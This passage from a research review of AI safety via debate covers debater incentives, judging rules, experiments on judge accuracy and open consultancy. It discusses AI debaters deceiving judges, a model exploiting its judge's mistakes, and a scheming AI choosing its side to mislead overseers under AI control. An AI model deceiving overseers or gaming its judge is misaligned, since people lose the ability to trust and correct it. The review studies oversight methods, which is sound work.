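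Shah saw identical answers as an example of the exploration problem, the common difficulty of getting a learning system to try enough different things. One standard remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour that shrinks as training goes on. While the bonus is large, it can lead debaters to give answers they would otherwise reject. Once it is gone, they may go back to giving identical answers, so the bonus helps only if they have found a good answer by then.

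Demski himself proposed another fix, in which Bob sees Alice's answer before choosing his own but the judge isn't told who answered first. Demski thought this would mostly solve the problem unless the debaters found ways to tell the judge. Alice could argue that Bob's answer is what someone would pick if they had seen hers and wanted something close to it. If she can inspect Bob's internal activations, she might even be able to prove it. Irving and colleagues had proposed giving debaters this access because it would make intentional lies easy to discover, so a designer who wants to hide the order may have to give up a way of catching lies.

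Kosoy tried to avoid that trade-off with four systems. A1 and A2 each write an answer and take no further part. A hidden coin flip makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent's reward is the probability that the judge finally gives its answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that probability. B1 and B2 then debate the answers without knowing the result of the coin flip. They can inspect each other but not A1 or A2, so they can't prove to the judge which answer came from the proponent. This keeps her unbiased, but the opponent still has an incentive to supply a convincing decoy rather than a true answer.

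The designer can also treat identical answers as a draw. Vojtěch Kovařík, another participant in the discussion, thought this might give better equilibria but a poor training signal. Kosoy proposed that the judge give probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the two answers are right, and that the debaters get p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. Identical answers then earn 0 each. Demski feared that training would stall there. Kosoy answered that a learning algorithm need not stay at 0 when rewards go up to 1, since it can keep trying other answers. She conceded that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers. The judge's bias can also return, because a judge used to hearing good answers from both sides may stop checking them.

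In Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which Demski relayed, the debaters defend two unrelated claims instead of answering the same question. Each attacks the other's case, and the judge decides who did better. This makes identical answers very unlikely. But the systems learn to defend claims rather than answer questions, so the user has to get answers indirectly. To ask about tomorrow's weather, for example, she would have a system defend the claim that it will convince her the first forecast it mentions is the best. Demski thought the proposal completely resolved his worry. Shah pointed out that answers are easier to compare when they address the same question, and Kosoy doubted that the proposal would remove the judge's bias.

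### Letting Bob concede

In a follow-up post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski pointed to another problem with needing Bob to disagree. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a neural network, they would want to penalise every lie it found. But in a zero-sum debate that ends with Alice telling the truth and Bob lying, they would be penalising Bob for the disagreement the debate requires of him.

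Demski's alternative lets a debater concede. After each turn, the judge decides whether the latest statement defeats the one before it. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. The larger penalty is meant to discourage last-minute lies. Suppose a convincing lie earns 1 point, an honest opponent will always refute it if given another turn, and the debate ends before that turn with probability p. If the refuted debater lost only 1 point, the lie's expected score would be 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is positive for any p above 0. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

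If both debaters are honest, Bob concedes at once, and neither gets much practice at refuting lies. A debater might also concede to a falsehood because it expects its opponent to answer a true objection with another convincing lie. After discussing the scheme with Shah, Demski acknowledged that he had not given much of an argument for preferring it to a zero-sum debate.

### Fixing the positions in advance

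Kosoy was puzzled that anyone would set up debate so that one side had to find a lie. She had always pictured a yes-or-no question with one debater arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". If the designer uses multiple-choice questions and assigns the positions in advance, the debaters can't give the same answer, and neither gets to choose first. As long as the assignment doesn't depend on which answer is true, the judge can't work out the answer from who argues for what and has to rely on the arguments.

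Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his worry. But he noted that it no longer makes sense to talk about a truth-telling equilibrium, because the debaters don't choose whether to give the true answer. The remaining question, which is narrower and easier to test, is whether a debater can convincingly expose a false claim if the debate goes on long enough.

He also passed on Misha Yagudin's criticism that yes-or-no questions are rarely as simple as they look. The right reply is often "it depends" or "both options are wrong". Debaters with fixed positions may then spend their time arguing about what the question means. Some assigned debates make this worse by ruling out agreement. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters that they could not concede or abandon the assigned statement.

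### OpenAI's rules for human debaters

OpenAI had already used fixed positions in experiments with human debaters in the second half of 2019. In the set-up that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

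The team took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A good question needed one clearly right answer that the debaters could find reliably but smart judges often missed. When the team tried to build dishonest cases, they found that several promising questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable, much as Yagudin's criticism would predict.

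The debaters moved simultaneously, and each had to make a positive case as well as attack the other's. The team had noticed that a dishonest debater did better when it set the framework for the discussion and left the honest one to criticize it. Each debater could then concede or challenge the other's objections. If a debater challenged an objection, the next round was about that objection alone, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

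The judge knew from the rules that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims, so she could accept anything both sides agreed on and rule against a debater she caught misleading her. This is much easier than weighing two whole arguments. That rule held in these experiments because the team had assigned the roles. When debaters choose their own answers, both may be honest or, early in training, both may be making things up.

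Barnes and colleagues argued that the judge's behaviour when both debaters lie doesn't affect optimal play. If complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is still the best strategy. But they thought training could be a problem, because a judge who reliably rewards only complete honesty may not reward a dishonest debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest, leaving it no way to learn the winning strategy gradually.

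### What a judge should make of an unchallenged claim

Christiano's reply to Demski gave a judging rule that depends on how much time remains. If no time remains, the judge makes her best guess from what she has heard. If there is time for N + 1 more steps and nobody challenges anything, she assumes that each debater could have defended any of its statements in a debate of length N.

Under this rule, Alice can no longer win the debate about the list of numbers just by calling Bob a liar, because a debater who supports its answer beats one who neither supports its own nor challenges the other's. Bob has said that the halves add up to 50 and 41. If Alice challenges neither figure, the judge assumes that both are defensible, adds them and gets 91. If Alice challenges the 50, the debate moves to that half of the list, where Bob must give two smaller subtotals. Nine halvings reduce a list of 1,024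 numbers to a pair that the judge can add herself.

Demski worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could save an indefensible claim for the last turn. Christiano replied that when no time is left, the judge should accept only what is self-evident to her and otherwise stay uncertain.

He did not present the rule as complete. Its assumption is false at the start of training, and even at the end, an unchallenged claim shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by disputing it. He thought the open research question was still what a judge should conclude when two conflicting answers both survive a short debate. In OpenAI's experiments, judges assumed that both answers were reasonable, and the more helpful debater usually won.

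The rule handles Demski's example because the judge goes by what each debater challenges rather than by who usually tells the truth. But a judge who has seen Alice be right 95 times out of 100 has to ignore that record every time. If the designer assigns the positions at random, the judge has no such record to ignore.

### Where the answers come from

In assigned debate, the debaters must be given answers to defend. Experimenters can supply a right answer and a wrong one for a physics problem with a known solution, but a person or an AI system has to come up with the answers to an open-ended question. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy. Copies of the AI then argue for and against the report, or for alternative reports. The debate can help people decide whether the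 report is good, but a system has to write the report first.

If a designer assigns Alaska to one debater and Bali to the other, no one defends Hawaii, even if it is the best place to go. A yes-or-no question works a little better. If the question is whether Alaska is the best destination, the debater assigned "no" can bring up Hawaii as an objection. But a verdict of "no" only rejects Alaska, and it would take another debate to decide whether Hawaii is the best.

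A series of yes-or-no debates can answer some questions. For example, if a sum is a whole number between 0 and 1,023, ten debates can find it by halving the range each time, starting with whether it is above 511. This doesn't work for choosing a holiday destination or a transport policy, because the options have no natural order and there is no complete list of them.

A designer can draw candidate answers from a model, but this again produces duplicates. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, some of the randomly paired responses reach the same answer by different reasoning. The paper treats these pairs as useful practice in confirming an answer, which makes sense when the aim is to improve the model's own judgement. But they give two opposing debaters nothing to dispute. And if the model never produces the right answer, the judge won't see it, however the responses are paired.

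Designs with a critic, such as Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment and Elasky and colleagues' proposer-critic debate, need only one answer, so they don't have to keep two answers distinct. But they depend on the first system to find a good answer.

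## Do judges find the truth when answers are assigned?

When two debaters are assigned different answers, researchers can measure how often the judge picks the right answer. They have done this with human and AI debaters and judges. The results depend heavily on what the judge already knows and can check.

### The standard experiment

Most of the later experiments resemble the one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024).

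1. The researchers take a question whose answer they know and pair the right answer with a plausible wrong one.
2. They bind one debater to each answer. The two debaters are usually copies of the same model.
3. The debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds, often three, under a word limit. In each round they write at the same time, so neither can see what the other is about to argue.
4. The judge reads the transcript, picks an answer and may also give a confidence.
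5. The researchers swap the positions and ask for another verdict.
6. They score the verdicts against the known answer.

Swapping corrects for two biases. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the transcript, so the researchers show them each debate in both orders. Some answers are also easier to defend than others, so if the debaters are different models, they exchange answers.

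Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. A debater's win rate is the share in which the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments. Suppose model A wins 80% of debates against model B when A has the right answer, and 40% when A has the wrong one. A's win rate is 60%. The judge is right in 80% of the debates where A has the right answer and 60% of the others, so judge accuracy is 70%. Researchers usually measure judge accuracy with two copies of one model, so that neither side has more skill.

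Developers can calculate a win rate without knowing the right answer, so they could train debaters to raise it even on questions the developers can't answer. This helps only if judge accuracy rises too, which it may not in consultancy. If half the consultants are assigned the wrong answer, a judge who believes every consultant gives them a win rate of 100% but is right only half the time.

### What judges believed beforehand

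A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it beforehand, so Carro and colleagues asked their judges for an answer both before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical topics, one of which was supersonic aircraft. Judges first said whether they thought anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s. According to the true one, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and held back an existing market. According to the false one, it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The judges chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

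About half of the participants started with the wrong belief about the general topic, so the researchers could count both the correct judgments that debate overturned and the mistakes it corrected.

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after judging a debate, 38 (41.3%) were right before and 53 (57.6%) were right after. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. Those who began with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20% to 44%. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

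The improvement from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but accuracy started low. Random guessing would get at least 53 out of 92 right about one time in eleven. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The result is better evidence that people can change their minds in the right direction than that they become reliable judges.

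Combining judges' votes helped. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. Judges who instead discussed the debate with one another gained nothing beyond what they had gained from reading it.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models. The models' training data probably covered many of the facts, and most of the models did well before reading any arguments.

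| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with about the same accuracy as judges. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by an amount that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.068) and may be due to chance. Gemma, a small open-weight model, had a large and significant loss. Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, since a consultant lowered its accuracy by about eight points.

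Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 in ability, and Gemma too far behind. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so should be even closer to the debaters. They also suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. A judge who already knows the answer has little to learn from the honest debater, but the dishonest one can still mislead her.

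To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false view of the general topic. When assigned a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than rejecting the arguments.

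### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject that more people feel strongly about than supersonic aircraft. The judges, who had to decide whether each claim was true or false, were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite sources that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false side. Judges could ask questions between rounds.

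Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The researchers highlight that accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%, while it raised the sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

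When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% still had it right at the end. In debate, a debater always defended the right answer, and mainstream judges abandoned it in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

However, the experiment's design may have made debate look better than it was. All 68 participants judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy more than it does the comparison of the same judges before and after a debate.

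Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the part of each human judge, with that person's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19. These simulated judges reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew whom they were trying to persuade and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%, close to the human figure. It's unclear why the personas raised accuracy, since they didn't make GPT-4o's verdicts on debates more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one. The later study by Carro and colleagues found no such benefit, and its models with instructed beliefs were close to human accuracy.

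For claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues used only model judges, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Consultants raised the judges' accuracy when they argued for the right answer and lowered it sharply when they argued for the wrong one. Accuracy varied less after debate, although GPT-4o's still depended on whether the debater arguing for the right answer spoke first.

### Earlier experiments with a hidden story

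The strongest results for assigned debate come from three earlier studies that share a design. The questions are about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection. Only the debaters can read the story. Because it is fiction, general knowledge is little help to the judge, and she has to rely on what the debaters tell her. Debaters can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text exactly.

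Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Khan and colleagues replaced them with AI models and selected for persuasiveness. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without arguments | After consultancy | After debate |
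|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | Not measured | 68% | 77% |

The study with human debaters, by Michael and colleagues, was the first to find that debate helped judges on a realistic task. Earlier studies using shorter debates about the same kind of story had found no benefit. In the new study, the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Debates took an average of 2.7 rounds and consultancies took 4, and the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the researchers added consultancy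 several months after they began collecting debates, so the conditions were not perfectly matched.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the errors. Michael and colleagues concluded that judges should be more accurate with more skilled debaters but less accurate with more skilled consultants.

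Their GPT-4 results fit this pattern. GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. It was also a poor debater that often failed to respond to its opponent, and 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate.

Khan and colleagues tested the prediction by varying how persuasive the models were. In their strongest version, a model wrote 16 candidate arguments and another model, without using the right answers, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. In a tournament among 20 such debaters, the more persuasive ones gained a larger advantage from being assigned the truth. The judge was also more accurate when copies of a persuasive debater argued against each other. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because selection made them better at defending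 wrong answers in particular.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed that training could do something similar. At each turn, their model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from each of them. The model learned to prefer the speech that led to higher judge confidence at the end. During training, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants in a similar way did not clearly change accuracy.

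Arnesen and colleagues also qualified the earlier comparison. They pointed out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps accuracy close to 50% however good the arguments are. They fine-tuned their own judge on human verdicts, partly to remove this tendency. With that judge, debate beat consultancy by 9 points, compared with 22 in the earlier study. The debaters were different too, so the judge may account for only part of the change.

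Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training also works on mathematics problems, using a critic instead of assigned answers. A model trained without an opponent soon learned to exploit its judge's mistakes, but the judge remained useful throughout debate training.

### How much of the gain comes from quotations?

A judge who hasn't read the story can learn a lot from a few well-chosen passages, even if the debaters never respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared four procedures to separate the effect of the passages from the effect of the debaters' responses to each other.

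| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can read and answer the other's opening speech | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with a single consultant. Seven of those points come from hearing both cases, without either side replying to the other. The other two may come from training rather than replies, because the debaters had trained against opponents and the consultants hadn't. Judges were also as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side could reply, as after two.

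Training mainly taught the debaters to supply more evidence. By the end, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultants quoted less as training went on, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Perhaps only the debaters learned to quote more because an opponent with good evidence makes an unsupported speech look weak.

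Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest debater more ways to explain the evidence away. The researchers warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell.

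These results support a narrower claim than the one Irving and colleagues made about refuting lies. In the hidden-story experiments with AI debaters, most of the benefit seems to come from having two advocates search a text for evidence and show it to a judge who can't read the text. This could still be useful when there is too much material for a person to read. But lacking a document is different from having it and being unable to follow the reasoning. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly without any debate.

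Results without a hidden text are weaker. In the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly. The human judges in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues did improve, although neither they nor the debaters had a source text to quote. Their final accuracy of 58% was well below the 84% and 88% that people reached with verified quotations, but the questions and the judges' starting points also differed. The COVID-19 experiment falls between these studies and the story experiments. Both sides had sources to cite, including the side defending the falsehood, whereas in the story experiments every verified quotation came from the one text that settled the question.

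### Measuring the reward for honesty

Judge accuracy measures how often the judge reaches the right answer, but it doesn't directly measure whether an AI would have done better by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever answer an AI chooses. She is accurate as long as the AI usually tells the truth, but she would believe a lie just as readily, so an AI trained on her verdicts would have no reason to be honest.

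They propose a measure called the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability she gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one instead. The two can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

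In a simultaneous debate between two copies of a model, the judge hears both cases in one transcript. If she gives the true answer a probability of 0.8, she has to give the false one 0.2, and the agent score difference is about 1.39. The agent score difference therefore amounts to a form of judge accuracy in this setting, but the two can differ widely in consultancy.

The researchers tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems, each with an invented wrong answer. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, which sometimes had a calculator. For these results, the researchers replaced the logarithms with a squared-error score, which equals twice the gap between p(true) and p(false).

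| Procedure | Agent score difference | Gap between p(true) and p(false) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| No arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate rewarded honesty the most, but not by much. The judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.81 with no arguments and about 0.85 after a simultaneous debate. Consultancy did far worse than giving the judge a single argument and no chance to ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Consultancy's poor result is a reason to be cautious about any study that reports only that debate beat consultancy.

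They also found that more persuasive debaters increased the reward for honesty, in line with Khan and colleagues' findings. But the experiment was small and used only one judge model. It also assumes that a model told to defend a wrong answer lies about as well as one that has its own reasons to deceive.

### From two given answers to real use

In all these experiments, exactly one of the two answers is right, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. An accuracy of 84% is well above that, but may still be too low to improve a system that already answers well.

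Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. For each question, one debater defends the system's answer and another defends the best alternative, and the judge is 84% accurate whenever one of the two is right. She upholds about 76 of the 90 right answers and rejects the other 14. Even if the alternative is right every time the system is wrong, she finds only about 8 more right answers. Following her verdicts would therefore give 84 right answers, 6 fewer than accepting all the system's answers. Her verdicts could still help identify answers that are more likely to be wrong, since she rejects about 23 and more than a third of those are wrong, compared with a tenth of the system's answers overall.

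The judge could do better by considering the system's record and demanding stronger evidence before rejecting its answer. But the problem Demski described begins this way, with a judge who relies on the record and stops listening to the arguments.

A judge who can abstain when unsure may be more accurate on the questions she does decide. In the study by Khan and colleagues, dropping human verdicts with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and left 65% of the questions. In the study by Carro and colleagues, keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75% but left just 28% of the verdicts.

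A more basic problem is that both answers may be wrong, as when nobody defends Hawaii. If the right answer is one of the two on only 60% of questions, a judge who picks it 84% of the time when it is there will be right on about half of all questions. OpenAI's judges could settle a question by catching one side misleading them, but this judge can't, because the other side may be wrong too.

The wrong answers in these studies may also be easier to beat than the ones a debater would look for. In the story experiments, the wrong answer was the most tempting of three that came with the question. Carro and colleagues wrote their own false statements and acknowledge that their results concern average cases rather than the worst falsehood an adversary could find. AI debaters may not have defended those falsehoods as well as they could, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment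 with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing.

For training, it also matters whether the judge's mistakes are random. If a judge with 84% accuracy makes mistakes at random, a debater that meets similar questions many times will still get more reward by telling the truth. But if she is always wrong about the same 16% of questions, the debater can learn to give the false answer to all of them.

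A result from Khan and colleagues suggests that judges make many of their mistakes consistently. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates three times and the majority vote was taken, errors fell by 19%, and further votes did not help. If the mistakes had been independent across votes, three votes would have removed more of them and additional votes would have kept helping. However, all the votes were on the same transcripts, so some of the remaining errors may have come from a weak argument that the honest debater would not repeat in a new debate.

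## What changes when an AI picks the side it will defend?

In the experiments on assigned answers, the researchers knew which answer was right and decided who would defend it. An AI system in use has to pick an answer itself. Fabien Roger argues in *Open consultancy* that developers can let even an AI that might be trying to deceive its users choose its own side, provided they train it to be as convincing as possible.

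### Why training to convince could favour the truth

In open consultancy, the AI's reward is the judge's confidence in the answer the AI picked. Suppose the judge accepts the AI's best case for the true answer 80% of the time and its best case for the false answer 60% of the time. An AI that tries to convince the judge of the false answer then earns a quarter less reward than it would by defending the true one. Training should gradually eliminate this behavior until the AI always defends the true answer. Users can then accept whichever answer it picks without asking the judge, and they will be right every time.

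The same judge is less accurate in ordinary consultancy, where a coin flip assigns the answer the AI defends. She is right 80% of the time when the assigned answer is true, but only 40% of the time when it is false, because she then has to reject the AI's case to be right. Her overall accuracy is 60%.

More generally, if she accepts the case for the true answer with probability t and the case for the false answer with probability f, she is right in consultancy with probability

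½ + (t − f)/2.

Open consultancy is always right if t is greater than f and the AI knows it. Roger adds that consultancy also needs a calibrated judge, who knows how convincing a correct answer ought to be. If a judge accepts any case they are more than 50% confident in, and they are 80% confident in the true case and 60% confident in the false one, they accept both and are right half the time.

Assigning the side by coin flip does better than letting the AI choose when the truth has no advantage. If t and f are equal, consultancy is right half the time, while an open consultant that prefers the false answer can defend it on every question without being accepted any less often. If the judge accepts the true case 60% of the time and the false case 80% of the time, consultancy is right 40% of the time and open consultancy is never right. Roger responds that a designer who knew this about a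 question should toss a coin for the answer instead of using the AI. That is fair, but a designer who can't answer the question often won't know which case is easier to make either.

He also lists some ways that both open consultancy and debate can fail. An AI that can cause a catastrophe in a few actions may not need to deceive people long enough for training to correct it. An AI may also avoid ever trying its best arguments for an answer it would rather not defend, so training can't reinforce them. Or it may be so persuasive that it can argue equally well for anything.

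### A noisy judge

Roger thinks open consultancy can even beat debate, because a judge's verdict on a single debate depends a lot on luck. In his model, each case has an average level of convincingness, and the judge's reaction varies randomly around it in a way the AI can't predict.

Suppose the true case averages 0.51 and the false case 0.49, a gap of 0.02. The noise on each is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a debate, the judge picks whichever case scores higher on the day. The difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2 × √2, or about 0.283, so the true answer wins with probability

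Φ(0.02 / 0.283) = Φ(0.071) ≈ 0.53,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Debate is right about 53% of the time. An open consultant can't foresee the noise, so it can only compare the averages. It defends the true answer every time.

If the noise were independent across debates, a designer could get a similar benefit by holding many debates on the same question and averaging the scores, but would need about 330 debates to be right 90% of the time. In open consultancy, this averaging happens during training. But the model describes an AI that has already finished learning, and a gap of 0.02 is hard to learn from scores that vary by ten times as much.

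The result also works in reverse. If the false answer has the edge of 0.02, debate is still right 47% of the time, but open consultancy is always wrong because it removes the noise from the judge's decisions and leaves only the slight bias.

Roger called his assumptions somewhat unrealistic. In his model, noise is independent and unpredictable, and hearing the two cases side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. The second assumption rules out most of what debate is supposed to do.

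Another of his toy models has a judge who can read only Spanish. The AI must support its answer with quotations from a text and doesn't know the judge's limitation. A Spanish quotation for the true answer makes her certain, and anything in another language leaves her at 50%. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, debate is right about 51% of the time. But an open consultant learns that the true answer occasionally wins outright, for reasons it can't work out, so it always argues for the true answer.

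Designers could also train a system to predict which side would win a debate and use its prediction as the answer, which would remove the noise that debate itself adds.

### Reasoning before committing

An AI that picks its own side can also work out the answer first. Roger gives the example of a mathematical statement that only a long computation can settle. A debater assigned to defend the statement has a 50% chance of refuting itself if it starts computing in front of the judge, so it does better to skip the computation and write something persuasive. An open consultant can do the whole computation and then defend the result. The judge might encourage this, because starting a line of reasoning without knowing where it will end could be a sign of good faith.

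A researcher behind the earlier consultancy experiments replied that debaters can reason first too. The model could sample many chains of reasoning, count how often each answer comes up, and feed the judge's verdicts back into that process. Roger agreed that this is a good way to argue for the right answer, but thought it might be a terrible way to argue for the wrong one. If all sound chains of reasoning end in "true", a debater assigned "false" has to keep sampling until a flawed one ends in "false", or write its justification separately.

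Roger suggested showing the judge an open consultant's reasoning as evidence in a debate between other systems. People could then see why the judge reached her verdict, but the verdict would be noisy again. He also suspected that on some tasks the reasoning would be so much better evidence than the debaters' speeches that calling the result a debate would be odd.

### Training the judge

A judge who learns from open consultancy can learn to trust the AI too much. If the AI usually picks the right answer, she learns that she does well by believing it. The AI then gets the highest reward whatever it writes, so training can't improve it. Demski described a similar problem for debates in which Alice answers first.

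Roger's solution is for the judge to score each case as if a coin had picked the side. If the judge is a model, developers can train it to do this by running ordinary consultancy on similar questions with known answers. They train an AI to defend randomly assigned sides while the judge learns to tell which sides are true. So open consultancy still involves some random assignment, at least when the judge needs training.

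### The case for even odds

The same researcher defended the coin flip because it shows how much the judge learns from the arguments rather than from the AI's choice. Methods that give judges different starting points are also harder to compare, because researchers have to correct for the difference. And people may find it harder to keep their confidence realistic when the odds are uneven.

The researcher didn't want anyone to use 50/50 consultancy to answer real questions, and thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its side. Roger accepted this. He thought ordinary consultancy was a reasonable baseline for studying why debate works or fails, but that a study of how to get useful answers from untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative. Elasky and colleagues later adopted open consultancy as their baseline because in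 it the lone AI never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

A 2026 comment on *When does debate help a weak judge* raised the argument for even odds again. The commenter worried that judges agree more readily with a lone AI, and that some accuracy measures penalise this even when the judge has learned nothing in either setting. Suppose half the solutions are wrong. A judge who accepts 90% of all solutions at random catches a tenth of the wrong ones, and a judge who accepts 50% at random catches half. Both are right half the time, but a measure that gives more weight to catching errors would score the second judge higher.

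### Does the truth have an edge without an opponent?

Akbir Khan, who led the study of persuasive debaters described earlier, objected to the condition that t is greater than f. He saw no reason to expect this to hold in consultancy when the AI knows far more than the judge. An AI can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who sees only one argument might accept it, whichever it is. In a debate, the non-expert sees both, and each side can attack the other's reasoning.

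His more general point was that the same argument may persuade one judge and not another, or work in consultancy and fail in debate. In a debate, raising the judge's confidence in one answer lowers her confidence in the other, which doesn't happen in separate consultancies. Khan thought that if the false case is more convincing, ordinary consultancy is clearly better, because a scheming AI that can choose its side will mislead the judge whenever it can.

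Roger still considered open consultancy a good baseline for AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their developers. In AI control, the overseer may be able to understand the AI's work but lack the time to check it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, especially on tasks where reasoning before answering doesn't help much. But he thought only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

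### Kenton and colleagues' experiment

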